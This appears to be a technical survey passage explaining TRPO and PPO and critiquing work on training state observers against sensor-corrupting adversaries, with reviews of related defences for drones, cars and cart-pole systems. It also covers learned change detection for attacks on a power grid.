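$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

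where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return. Any change that raises the right-hand side above that level must therefore raise the true return too. An algorithm that maximised it at every update would never make the policy worse.

It would also hardly make the policy better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in Schulman and colleagues' experiments, $C$ is 39,600 times $\varepsilon$, so a KL divergence of only 0.01 would incur a penalty of 396 times the largest advantage. Almost no step is worth that. The practical algorithm drops the penalty and sets a limit $\delta$ on the divergence instead. It also replaces the maximum over all states, which nobody can check, with the average over the states in the data:

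$$\text{maximise } L(\pi_{\text{new}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \delta$$

The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the *trust region*. Schulman and colleagues set $\delta = 0.01$ for every robot task. They compared TRPO with the older natural gradient method, which follows the same direction but fixes the penalty coefficient rather than the size of the change. Even with a tuned step size, the older method never got a simulated hopper or walker to move forward, while TRPO learned both gaits.

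### One update

TRPO first runs the current policy with its weights fixed. In the robot experiments, one update used 50,000 simulated steps for the easiest robot, a swimmer, and a million for the hopper and the walker.

The algorithm then needs an advantage for each recorded action. The original version adds up the rewards that followed the action. Gupta and Yang instead used a later refinement, *generalised advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined with TRPO. A second network learns to predict the value $V(s)$, and the estimate combines its prediction errors over the following steps:

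$$d_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, d_{t+l}$$

In the tilted drone example, the correct values are 10 for level, 8.1 for tilted and 0 for crashed. If the drone waits and happens to come level, $d_t = 0.9 \times 10 - 8.1 = +0.9$. If it waits and crashes, $d_t = -8.1$. The average is −3.6, the true advantage of waiting, but a single lucky wait gives the same +0.9 as a correction, so it takes a large batch to tell the two actions apart.

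The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses one prediction error, which varies little but is wrong wherever the value network is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses all later rewards, so it does not need an accurate value network but accumulates the randomness of every later step. Schulman and colleagues tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart and got the best results, averaged over 21 runs, with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. They refit the value network only after the policy update, because if it were refitted first and overfit the new batch, every $d_t$ would be pushed to zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

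After estimating the advantages, TRPO looks for the best change $\Delta$ to the weights. Near the old policy, the surrogate changes by approximately $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is its gradient, and the average KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the action probabilities. The best direction is $v = F^{-1}g$, which, relative to $g$, has smaller components along combinations with a strong effect and larger components along those with little effect.

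Computing $F$ in full would be impractical. Even the small network that Schulman and colleagues trained to play Atari games had 33,500 weights, so its matrix would have had over a billion entries. The *conjugate gradient* method approximates $v$ using products of $F$ with a vector, which software can compute without constructing $F$. Ten rounds were enough, and because these products used only a tenth of the data, together they took about as much computation as the gradient itself.

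The length of the step follows from the constraint:

$$\Delta = \beta v, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{v^\top F v}}$$

This makes the step independent of the scale of the rewards. If every advantage doubles, $v$ doubles and $\beta$ halves. (Gupta and Yang write the advantage estimate with an extra factor of $1-\lambda$, which makes no difference for the same reason.)

The slope and the bowl are only approximations, so TRPO finishes with a *line search*. It computes the surrogate and the average divergence for the proposed policy on the recorded data. If the divergence exceeds the limit or the surrogate hasn't improved, it shortens the step and checks again. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

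For continuous actions such as thrust, the policy is usually a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from the network. If the spread $\sigma$ stays fixed and the mean moves by $m$, the KL divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows

$$m = \sigma\sqrt{2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.14\,\sigma$$

If thrust commands have a standard deviation of 1 newton, one update can shift their mean by at most about 0.14 newtons when the shift is the same in every state. The limit applies to each update separately, so a hundred updates in the same direction could move the mean by about 14 newtons.

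### PPO, the simpler successor

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) keeps the aim of small policy changes but drops the matrix, the conjugate gradients and the line search. With $\rho_t$ for the probability ratio, Schulman and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. Making a good action more likely raises the objective only until its ratio reaches 1.2, and making a bad action less likely raises it only until the ratio falls to 0.8. Because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction always lowers it by the full amount. On the seven robot tasks where training with no limit on the policy change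 averaged −0.39, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty averaged 0.74.

Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes without strictly limiting their size. In the drone example, the objective keeps rising until the probability of correcting has gone from 0.8 to 0.96. The probability of waiting then falls from 0.2 to 0.04, a ratio of 0.2, which is far outside the intended range. The KL divergence in the tilted state is about 0.18. TRPO with a KL limit of 0.01 applied to that state would have stopped at a probability of correcting of about 0.85. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) states more generally that clipping cuts off large ratios without bounding the KL divergence.

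Real training runs are less extreme on average. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared successive policies while training a simulated humanoid. PPO's largest ratios kept exceeding the clipping limit, but with well-tuned settings its average KL divergence stayed moderate. The first gradient step on each batch starts from a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so that step can overshoot the limit. Once a ratio is outside the range, its gradient is zero, so clipping does not bring it back.

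PPO also beat TRPO on most of the robot benchmarks in its original paper, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of clipping. Engstrom and colleagues found nine additional techniques in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, that the TRPO baselines lacked. These mattered more to the final reward than the choice between the two algorithms. One of the techniques normalises each input, and another limits its size, usually to ten standard deviations. Together they would reduce the effect of a very large sensor fault, but an error of two standard deviations, like the one in Gupta and Yang's basic setting, would pass unchanged.

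PPO's main advantage for later work on sensor corruption is that a defender can train the policy to resist false inputs by adding a term to the objective and using ordinary gradient steps. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) analyse three such defences in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them, Radial and WocaR-RL, build PPO's clipped ratio directly into the added term.

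### What the "trust" refers to

The surrogate predicts the true return only close to the current policy, and the trust region is the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on that prediction. The term does not refer to whether a sensor is trustworthy. The constraint compares two successive policies on the same input, whereas a sensor attack gives a single policy a false input in place of the true one.

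Consider a policy that reads a single number $x$ and acts with mean $kx$ and spread $\sigma$. An update changes $k$ to $k'$, and an attack adds an error $e$ to the reading:

$$\text{Change from the update:} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{k'}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \frac{(k'-k)^2x^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{Change from the attack:} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid x+e)\big) = \frac{k^2e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

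TRPO limits only how much each update changes the policy, so an update that leaves $k$ unchanged satisfies the constraint however large $k$ is. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and typical readings are about 0.01. Each update can then raise $k$ by about 14, so if the reward favours strong reactions, $k$ can reach 1,000 after 71 updates. (Schulman and colleagues ran 200 on each robot.) An error of 0.0158, the largest that Gupta and Yang's adversary could add in the basic setting, would then shift the mean action by about 16 standard deviations. This gives a KL divergence of about 125, over 12,000 times what TRPO allows in one update.

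Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, treat the two changes separately by keeping TRPO's constraint and adding a penalty on how much the action probabilities change when the input shifts slightly. On the simulated swimmer, they disturbed the inputs of trained policies, both at random and in the most harmful direction they could find. As the errors grew, the reward fell much faster for plain TRPO than for the version with the penalty, so the trust region evidently hadn't provided that protection by itself. Andam and colleagues use similar mathematics to bound the loss from false inputs, but their bounds compare the policy's responses to true and false inputs.

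### Guarantees that lapse in practice

The proof that the return never falls applies to the version with the full penalty and exact advantages. TRPO as people run it has neither. A fixed limit leaves a weaker guarantee, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out. One update can lower the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

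where $\varepsilon'$ is the largest average advantage, in absolute terms, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 1,400 times $\varepsilon'$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole return can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty unless $\varepsilon'$ is below about 0.07.

Averaging the KL divergence over states also allows large policy changes in rare states. A Gaussian policy can meet a limit of 0.01 by shifting its mean by 0.14 standard deviations in every state, or by 1.4 standard deviations in 1% of states and not at all in the rest. For a drone, that 1% might be the steep tilts just before a crash. Schulman and colleagues could compare the average with the maximum only on the pole-balancing task, where limiting the maximum gave similar results but somewhat slower learning. The comparison is reassuring about learning speed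 on that easy task, but it provides little evidence about behaviour in rare states on harder ones.

Both guarantees also assume that the advantages are correct, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out estimation error. The line search doesn't correct this error, because it checks the improvement against the same estimates. If a batch contains mostly lucky waits, the surrogate will favour waiting, and the line search won't catch the mistake.

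TRPO nevertheless tends to improve steadily in experiments, though it is less clear how much of that comes from the trust region. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that tuning and practical details may account for part of the success, and reports that plain policy gradients stayed within the ratio limit that PPO often breaks. Too much restraint also hinders learning. In *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026), PPO's updates on a simulated humanoid shrank over time until learning stagnated. The paper proposes replacing the limit on the KL divergence with a requirement that the old and new action probabilities overlap enough.

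The lower bound also assumes that the two policies it compares act in the same environment. Training against an adversary breaks this assumption, because the adversary is part of the observer's environment and changes during training. Gupta and Yang hold one network fixed while they update the other, so any improvement is an improvement against that particular opponent. Once the opponent changes, the value estimates are out of date. The two networks' rewards also sum to zero, so their returns can't both keep rising.

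Alternating updates can lead to a cycle. Suppose the adversary always adds 0.0158 to a reading, and the observer learns to subtract 0.0158. The adversary then switches to subtracting, and the estimate is wrong by 0.0316, twice the error without an observer. The observer learns to add, the adversary switches back, and so on. Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, so limiting the step size would only slow the cycle. Known convergence results for such updates require the return to be strictly convex in one player's parameters and strictly concave in the other's. Gupta and Yang note that neural networks don't meet this condition, so the training may never settle.

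## Training an observer against an adversary that corrupts the sensors

Gupta and Yang start with a fixed controller that already balances a pole on a cart. They train only two networks, an adversary $g$ that falsifies the measurement and an observer $h$ that estimates the state from it. The observer is therefore trained on attacks that the adversary generates during training, so an engineer doesn't have to supply a list of faults.

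### One return, two opponents

A single number scores both networks, the controller's expected return:

$$J(g,h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t)\Big], \qquad u_t = \pi\big(h(g(x_t))\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed controller. The observer tries to raise $J$ and the adversary tries to lower it, which makes the game *zero-sum*. Both may randomise, because a predictable choice is easier to exploit. A *saddle point*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair $(g^*,h^*)$ from which neither side gains by changing alone:

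$$J(g^*,h) \;\le\; J(g^*,h^*) \;\le\; J(g,h^*) \qquad \text{for all } g \text{ and } h$$

(Gupta and Yang print these inequalities the other way round, as if $J$ were a cost. Their text treats it as a reward, and the signs here follow the text.)

The right-hand inequality matters most to a defender because it makes $J(g^*,h^*)$ the worst-case return of the observer $h^*$ against any adversary within the budget. That return can still be low, since even the best observer may fail to keep the pole up if the budget is large enough.

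TRPO trains the observer as an ordinary policy whose input is the measurement and whose action is the state estimate. The controller, the pole and the adversary together form its environment, and its reward is the same as the controller's. The true state is available in the simulator, but training does not use it as a target for the observer.

### The right action from a wrong estimate

Only the return matters, so the observer doesn't have to recover the true state. Gupta and Yang point out that any estimate is good enough if the controller responds to it as it would to the true state.

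For example, a controller might push the cart with a force of $10\theta + 2\dot\theta$ newtons, where $\dot\theta$ is the pole's angular velocity. If the pole is motionless and leans by 0.01 radians, the correct force is 0.1 newtons. An observer that reports an upright pole rotating at 0.05 radians per second gets both the angle and the angular velocity wrong, but the controller still applies 0.1 newtons. The cart and pole have four state variables and the controller produces one force, so if the controller is linear, a three-dimensional set of wrong estimates gives the correct force.

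This makes the observer's task easier than the limits on state recovery imply. The observer doesn't need to distinguish between two states that produce identical data if both require the same action. However, the estimate suits only one controller. If an engineer later replaces that controller or uses the estimate for a collision warning, the estimate may be meaningless.

*Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (2025) corrects the control input rather than the corrupted reading. Conventional estimators compute residuals for a car that follows another, and a PPO agent learns from these residuals what correction to add.

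### Fictitious play and what it guarantees

Gupta and Yang call their training scheme *fictitious play*, after a method that George Brown proposed in 1951 for solving games. In each round, each player picks the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices, these frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

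The cycle in which the adversary adds or subtracts 0.0158 and the observer tries to undo it shows what converges when both players respond to averages instead. Suppose that the adversary adds in round 1, the observer guesses correctly, and both players repeat their last choice in a tie. Working through the rounds by hand gives the following at the moments when the adversary is about to switch:

| Rounds played | Share of rounds in which the adversary added | Length of the run just ended |
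|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 6 |
| 21 | 71% | 14 |
| 43 | 35% | 22 |
| 73 | 62% | 30 |

The share approaches one half, which is the equilibrium, but the adversary's current choice never settles, and its runs of adding or subtracting grow longer. Robinson's theorem therefore applies to an observer that picks at random among all its past versions, but not to the latest version alone. The average error at equilibrium is 0.0158, exactly what it would be without an observer, because the observer in this small game has no information about the sign of the error.

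Convergence can also be extremely slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a zero-sum game with 76 choices per player in which the distance from equilibrium, measured by what the players could gain by switching, shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/8}$ after $t$ rounds. Halving this distance takes 256 times as many rounds. Convergence is even slower in larger games of the same family. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games with many equilibria the averages keep moving for ever instead of settling on one equilibrium. That matters less to a defender, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

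What Gupta and Yang run is not fictitious play in Brown's sense. Each network trains against the opponent's *current* weights, not against an average of its past versions, and each turn improves the network without necessarily finding the best response. With $\psi$ for the adversary's weights and $\xi$ for the observer's, the update rules are

$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k - \eta\,\nabla_\psi J(\psi_k,\xi_k), \qquad \xi_{k+1} = \xi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\xi J(\psi_k,\xi_k)$$

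The *simultaneous* version updates both networks at every $k$. The *sequential* version updates the adversary when $k$ is odd and the observer when $k$ is even. The signs are again printed as if $J$ were a cost. In practice, a TRPO update replaces the plain gradient step.

Whether the two players update simultaneously or in turn can matter. In the toy game $J = \psi\xi$, the only equilibrium is at zero. Each simultaneous update multiplies the players' distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so with a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ the distance doubles after about 140 updates. Sequential updates circle the equilibrium without converging or diverging. On the pendulum, Gupta and Yang's learning curves look broadly alike under both schedules.

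### What the equilibrium theorem proves

The paper's one theorem concerns a different gap, between ideal rules and the rules a neural network can represent. It shows that some pair of networks forms a *3ε-equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain more than $3\varepsilon$ by switching.

For their theorem, Gupta and Yang assume that a saddle point $(g^*,h^*)$ exists among all possible rules. Every finite zero-sum game has one if the players may randomise, but here the players choose among infinitely many functions. Even some simple games in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1 have no saddle point. The paper doesn't show that the sensor game has one. The theorem is about approximating a saddle point, so it doesn't apply if none exists.

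The theorem also requires that for every observer $h$, some network earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of $h$'s against *every* adversary, and that the same holds for adversaries. Large networks can closely imitate any continuous function over a bounded range, but closely imitating an observer's estimates doesn't ensure a similar return. If two observers differ slightly when the pole is about to pass the angle that ends an episode, one run may earn nearly 80 and the other at most 16 because it stops at step 200. Gupta and Yang assume that small changes in the estimate cause only proportionally small changes in the controller's force, which would help, but their proof never uses this assumption.

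Given both assumptions, the proof is short. Let $g_\psi$ and $h_\xi$ be the networks that approximate $g^*$ and $h^*$. Then for any rival observer $h$,

$$J(g_\psi,h) \le J(g^*,h)+\varepsilon \le J(g^*,h^*)+\varepsilon \le J(g_\psi,h^*)+\varepsilon \le J(g_\psi,h_\xi)+2\varepsilon$$

The outer two steps use the approximation and the inner two use the saddle point. A similar chain bounds the adversary's gain. This version gives a bound of $2\varepsilon$. Gupta and Yang get $3\varepsilon$ because they add an extra $\varepsilon$ for a step that already follows from the saddle point.

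So good networks exist if the assumptions hold. Whether training finds them is a separate matter, which the theorem doesn't address.

### The pendulum experiment

The controller came ready-trained with Roboschool, a simulator package from OpenAI. Besides the sine, which the adversary attacks, it receives the cosine of the pole's angle, the angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed. Gupta and Yang ran the undisturbed system 1,000 times, found a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.00789$ for the sine, and set the adversary's budget in multiples of it:

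| Budget | Largest shift in the sine | As a lean | Share of the angle that ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 0.016 | 0.9° | 8% |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.032 | 1.8° | 16% |
| $8\sigma$ | 0.063 | 3.6° | 32% |

A perfectly balanced pole earns a reward of 0.08 at each of 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 80. Gupta and Yang take 0 as the adversary's best result, which occurs when the pole falls at once. However, the return can fall below 0, because any lean between about 4.6 and 11.5 degrees gives a negative reward without ending the episode. An adversary that held the pole at 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) throughout would push the return to about −69.

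They first trained the adversary alone, with a budget of $2\sigma$ and no observer. For about 1,900 episodes it did almost no harm. Then it learned a pattern of small errors that toppled the pole, and the return collapsed. A controller that withstands untrained interference of two standard deviations can therefore still fail under well-chosen errors of the same size.

When the observer was also trained, each turn lasted 15,000 time steps, and Gupta and Yang ran five trials for each budget and schedule. For small errors, the trained observer undid the attack in most cases and the return came close to 80, but for large errors the method failed. The paper shows one learning curve per setting, chosen as typical, and gives no table of final returns, so it is hard to say where between $2\sigma$ and $8\sigma$ the defence starts to fail.

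The geometry may explain this pattern. The simulated sensors are noiseless, so the cosine gives the exact size of the lean. The corrupted sine still has the right sign whenever the true sine is larger than the budget, so the direction is in doubt only within 0.9 degrees of upright at $2\sigma$ and within 3.6 degrees at $8\sigma$. Gupta and Yang don't report which measurements the observer used. If it relied on the cosine, it would do worse with a real, noisy sensor.

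### What the experiment leaves untested

The most serious omission is that Gupta and Yang never freeze the finished observer and train a new adversary against it. Their curves contain abrupt drops, which they attribute to the other player having just learned a very good response, so a return near 80 may fall on the adversary's next turn. The turns were also short. Those 1,900 harmless episodes were almost all full length, so they took about 1.9 million steps, or well over 100 turns. A fair test would need to train the new adversary for at least that long.

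A much simpler defence is possible because the attacked channel never changes. A defender who knows that only the sine can be false could ignore it and estimate the lean, including its sign, from successive readings of the angular velocity and the known push on the cart. Kalman filters routinely do this. Gupta and Yang don't compare their observer with any filter, so the experiment can't show that learning was needed.

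Without a memory, their own observer can't do the same. Suppose it ignored both the sine and the cosine, so that the cart's acceleration $u$ depended on the current position $p$, speed and angular velocity through some linear rule $u = k_1 p + k_2\dot p + k_3\dot\theta$. Near upright, the pole's angular acceleration is roughly $a\theta - bu$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Disturbances then grow or shrink as $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

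$$s^4 + (bk_3-k_2)\,s^3 - (a+k_1)\,s^2 + ak_2\,s + ak_1 = 0$$

They all die out only if every coefficient is positive. The last coefficient is positive only if $k_1 > 0$, and the middle one only if $k_1 < -a$. These conditions can't both hold because $a$ is positive, so no such rule can keep the pole up indefinitely. A strong response to angular velocity could still slow the fall, perhaps enough for the pole to last 1,000 steps. An observer without memory has to rely on the false sine or the nearly useless cosine, but a short memory is enough to avoid both.

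### A car that learns how much to trust each sensor

In the same year, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, gave the defender a memory and a simpler job. Their simulated car follows another and needs to know its speed $v$. It has four sources: a camera, a radar, a roadside sensor and a radio beacon from the car in front. The estimate is a weighted average, and the car learns the weights:

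$$\hat v = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,(v + e_k + a_k) = v + \sum_k w_k e_k + \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The noise in source $k$ is $e_k$, and the attacker's error is $a_k$, which is limited to between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second depending on the source. The attacker aims to make the gap between the cars either shorter or longer than ideal, since a short gap risks a collision and a long one wastes road space. Both players use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, instead of TRPO. Each has an LSTM, a network that keeps a running summary of earlier inputs.

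The summary covers 66 steps. At each step the car moves its speed a tenth of the way towards the estimate, so an old estimate loses a tenth of its influence each time, and after 66 steps less than a thousandth remains. (That is 6.6 seconds at ten readings a second. The paper prints a sampling period of 1, which doesn't fit.)

When the attacker could falsify only the beacon, the car learned to shift weight to the other sources, even though the beacon was the least noisy of the four. The excess cost fell to zero within 100 seconds. When the attacker could falsify all four sources, the car kept switching its weight between them to be less predictable. The gap still ended up about 10 metres off, but the error stopped growing. A persistent bias in the speed estimate is dangerous in this model because its effect on the gap accumulates. An estimate that stays 0.5 metres per second too high shortens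 the gap by 10 metres in 20 seconds.

The learned weights beat fixed weights from a Kalman filter that knew the noise levels, but this is a weak baseline because fixed weights can't respond to any attack. Even so, one constant set of weights might have done well in the hardest case. With all the weight on the source with the lowest limit, the attack can shift the estimate by at most 0.5 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second for equal weights. The car doesn't know the limits in advance, but Ferdowsi and colleagues don't test whether it discovers them.

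The car's network receives its own past weights and the past deviations of the gap, but not the four readings themselves, so it can't detect when one source disagrees with the other three. The method also assumes that the gap measurement is protected and therefore correct. The car could use that measurement and its own speed to calculate the speed of the car in front without any of the four sources, which would largely solve the problem.

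Ferdowsi and colleagues also state that training converges to an equilibrium, but their only support is a citation to Heinrich and Silver's work on self-play. Heinrich and co-authors had adapted fictitious play to games with many moves, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes. Heinrich and Silver's version trains an extra network to imitate each player's average past behaviour, which fictitious play's guarantee depends on, but the car's algorithm has no such network.

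A later overview, *Convergence of Communications, Control, and Machine Learning* (2023), describes a run in which one sensor's weight rose close to 1 and the others fell close to 0. That is the right response if the other sensors are under attack and remain so. If the attacker then moves to the trusted sensor, nearly all of the new error reaches the estimate until the weights change again.

### Memory, and attacks that move

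Recent methods address several of these weaknesses, usually by giving the observer a history. Suppose a drone hovers at a constant height and the adversary can shift the altimeter reading by at most 5 metres. A reading of 105 metres puts the true height between 100 and 110. If the next reading is 97, the height must also lie between 92 and 102, which leaves 100 to 102. To keep the drone uncertain, the adversary has to shift every reading by nearly the same amount. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) tracks the set of possible true states that fit the history. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains a recurrent network to produce a set of guesses at the true state from past observations and actions, which suits systems too large for an exact calculation.

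Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained an observer for a simulated drone without any learned adversary. First, a "teacher" network receives the sensor data together with the facts of the attack: which sensor is false, by how much and for how long. It compresses all this into 20 numbers, and a PPO controller learns to fly from them. A "student" network then learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone, since no real drone receives a description of the attack. Part of the student's training loss is

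$$\|l_t-\bar l_t\|^2 + \|a(l_t)-a(\bar l_t)\|^2$$

where $\bar l_t$ is the teacher's summary, $l_t$ the student's, and $a$ the controller's action. The second term penalises the student for errors that change the action, which turns Gupta and Yang's remark about preserving the right action into an explicit goal.

With ARMOR, the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal in 83% to 94% of flights, depending on which of five sensors was false. A controller trained against a learned adversary did so in 78% to 92%, and neither controller crashed the drone. The gap was much wider for attacks not seen in training. After training on false GPS data only, ARMOR succeeded in 60% of flights with a false gyroscope, while the adversarially trained controller succeeded in none. ARMOR's rate fell to 50% when the accelerometer was false too. All the attacks followed preset patterns such as drifts and oscillations.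 Dash and colleagues never let an adversary search for ARMOR's weak points, so these success rates apply only to the attacks tested and could be far above the worst case.

*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) uses no attack examples. Its method learns from clean data what consistent readings look like, removes readings that don't fit, and passes the rest to an ordinary estimator. It allows the attacked sensors to change at every time step, the case Gupta and Yang left out.

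*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) provides the closest thing to the missing Kalman comparison, though its method uses probability theory and no reinforcement learning. The method balances a pole on a cart with a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit, and continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack. For example, the encoder affects the estimates of position and speed, while the camera affects position and angle, so alerts for both position and speed suggest that the encoder is under attack. The algorithm switches off a suspect sensor and recalculates the recent estimates without it.

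In the hardest test, the attack moved from the encoder to the inertial unit and then to the camera within four seconds. In this and every other longer attack, the pole fell in all 50 runs with every rival filter, including three Kalman filters designed to resist outliers. These filters gave less weight to suspicious data and relied on their own predictions, which became less accurate the longer the attack lasted. Andersson and Dán's algorithm failed far less often because it kept using the sensors that still worked. A Kalman baseline might therefore not have outperformed Gupta and Yang's observer unless the filter could identify which channel to ignore.

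One version of the algorithm also chose pushes on the cart that would make false sensor readings easier to recognise. When the encoder attack had ended but the inertial unit was still giving false readings, these pushes helped the algorithm recognise sooner that the encoder was reliable again. However, the attacks were constant offsets, and no adversary adapted to the defence.

A fleet can apply the same all-or-nothing weighting to whole robots. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulate taxis that report false positions to attract passengers they never collect. Small shifts in position are hard to detect from location data, so the monitor also counts missed pickups. It drops a taxi from the plan when the combined evidence is strong enough.

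Choosing the right weights is not always enough. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests a robot-arm controller that takes camera images, and rescales the internal weights that set how strongly it attends to each input. Performance didn't recover even when the experimenters knew which camera had failed and shifted attention towards the arm's joint sensors. Controllers trained on blacked-out images coped with the fault, but copying selected attention ratios from them into a controller without that training didn't transfer the ability.

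## Learning when to raise an alarm

A detector leaves the readings as they are and decides, after each new one, whether to declare an attack or keep watching. Since an alarm ends the watch, this is a *stopping problem*, in which the only choice is when to stop. An alarm before any attack has begun is false and may abort a good flight, while a late alarm leaves the vehicle acting on false data in the meantime. Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid*, put both costs into one formula. If the attack begins at step $\tau$ and the alarm comes at step $\Gamma$, the detector should minimise

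$$P(\Gamma < \tau) + c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\Gamma-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, which has a penalty of 1. The second is the average delay, with a penalty of $c$ for each step. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*.

### Why single readings make poor alarms

Classifying single readings is a different task from deciding when to raise an alarm, and a detector that classifies well can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy readings. At 50 checks a second, it raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, or 180 times per hour of flight. To average one false alarm in 100 hours of flight, it could flag only one healthy reading in 18 million.

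The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, gets much closer to such a rate by adding up weak evidence. For each residual $r_t$, it compares the probability of that value under attack with its probability when the sensor is healthy, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(r_t)}{p_{\text{healthy}}(r_t)}\right)$$

Take the drone's altimeter, whose healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 2 metres, and an attack that raises their average from 0 to 2 metres. Each residual then adds $0.5\,(r_t-1)$ to the total, which tends to fall when the sensor is healthy and rises by about 0.5 a step during the attack. With the alarm set at 15, the test catches the attack after about 30 readings, or 0.6 seconds. False alarms come at least $e^{15}$ readings apart on average, which is 18 hours. The three-standard-deviation rule, with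 its false alarm every seven seconds, needs about 44 readings to catch the same attack. (Both calculations assume that healthy residuals are independent of one another, which requires an accurate filter model.)

For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting an attack, but it requires the distribution of sensor readings under attack. A defender can record as much healthy data as necessary but can't know in advance what an attack will look like, because the attacker chooses its form. Kurt and colleagues therefore turned to reinforcement learning.

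### A learned alarm for the power grid

The detector monitors a simulated power grid with 23 meters and 13 unknown phase angles. The grid has two hidden states, before and after an attack starts, so the task is a partially observable Markov decision process with two actions, *continue* and *stop*.

At each step, a Kalman filter estimates the phase angles, and the detector adds up the squared differences between the 23 measurements and the values implied by this estimate. It sorts the sum into one of four levels. A single high level could come from noise or from an attack, so the detector uses the last four levels together. There are $4^4 = 256$ possible sequences, and a table stores two numbers for each, the expected future penalty for continuing and for stopping, which makes 512 numbers in all.

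An algorithm called SARSA learns the table by trial and error. After taking action $a$ on window $o$ and paying cost $r$, it sees the next window $o'$, picks the next action $a'$, and moves the old entry a tenth of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + 0.1\,\big(r + Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\big)$$

Training took 800,000 simulated episodes. The attack began at step 100 in half of them and at step 1 in the rest, because a detector that stops early would otherwise rarely encounter an attack. The detector does not use deep learning, and the system it monitors is not a vehicle. Kurt and colleagues suggest neural networks as a next step.

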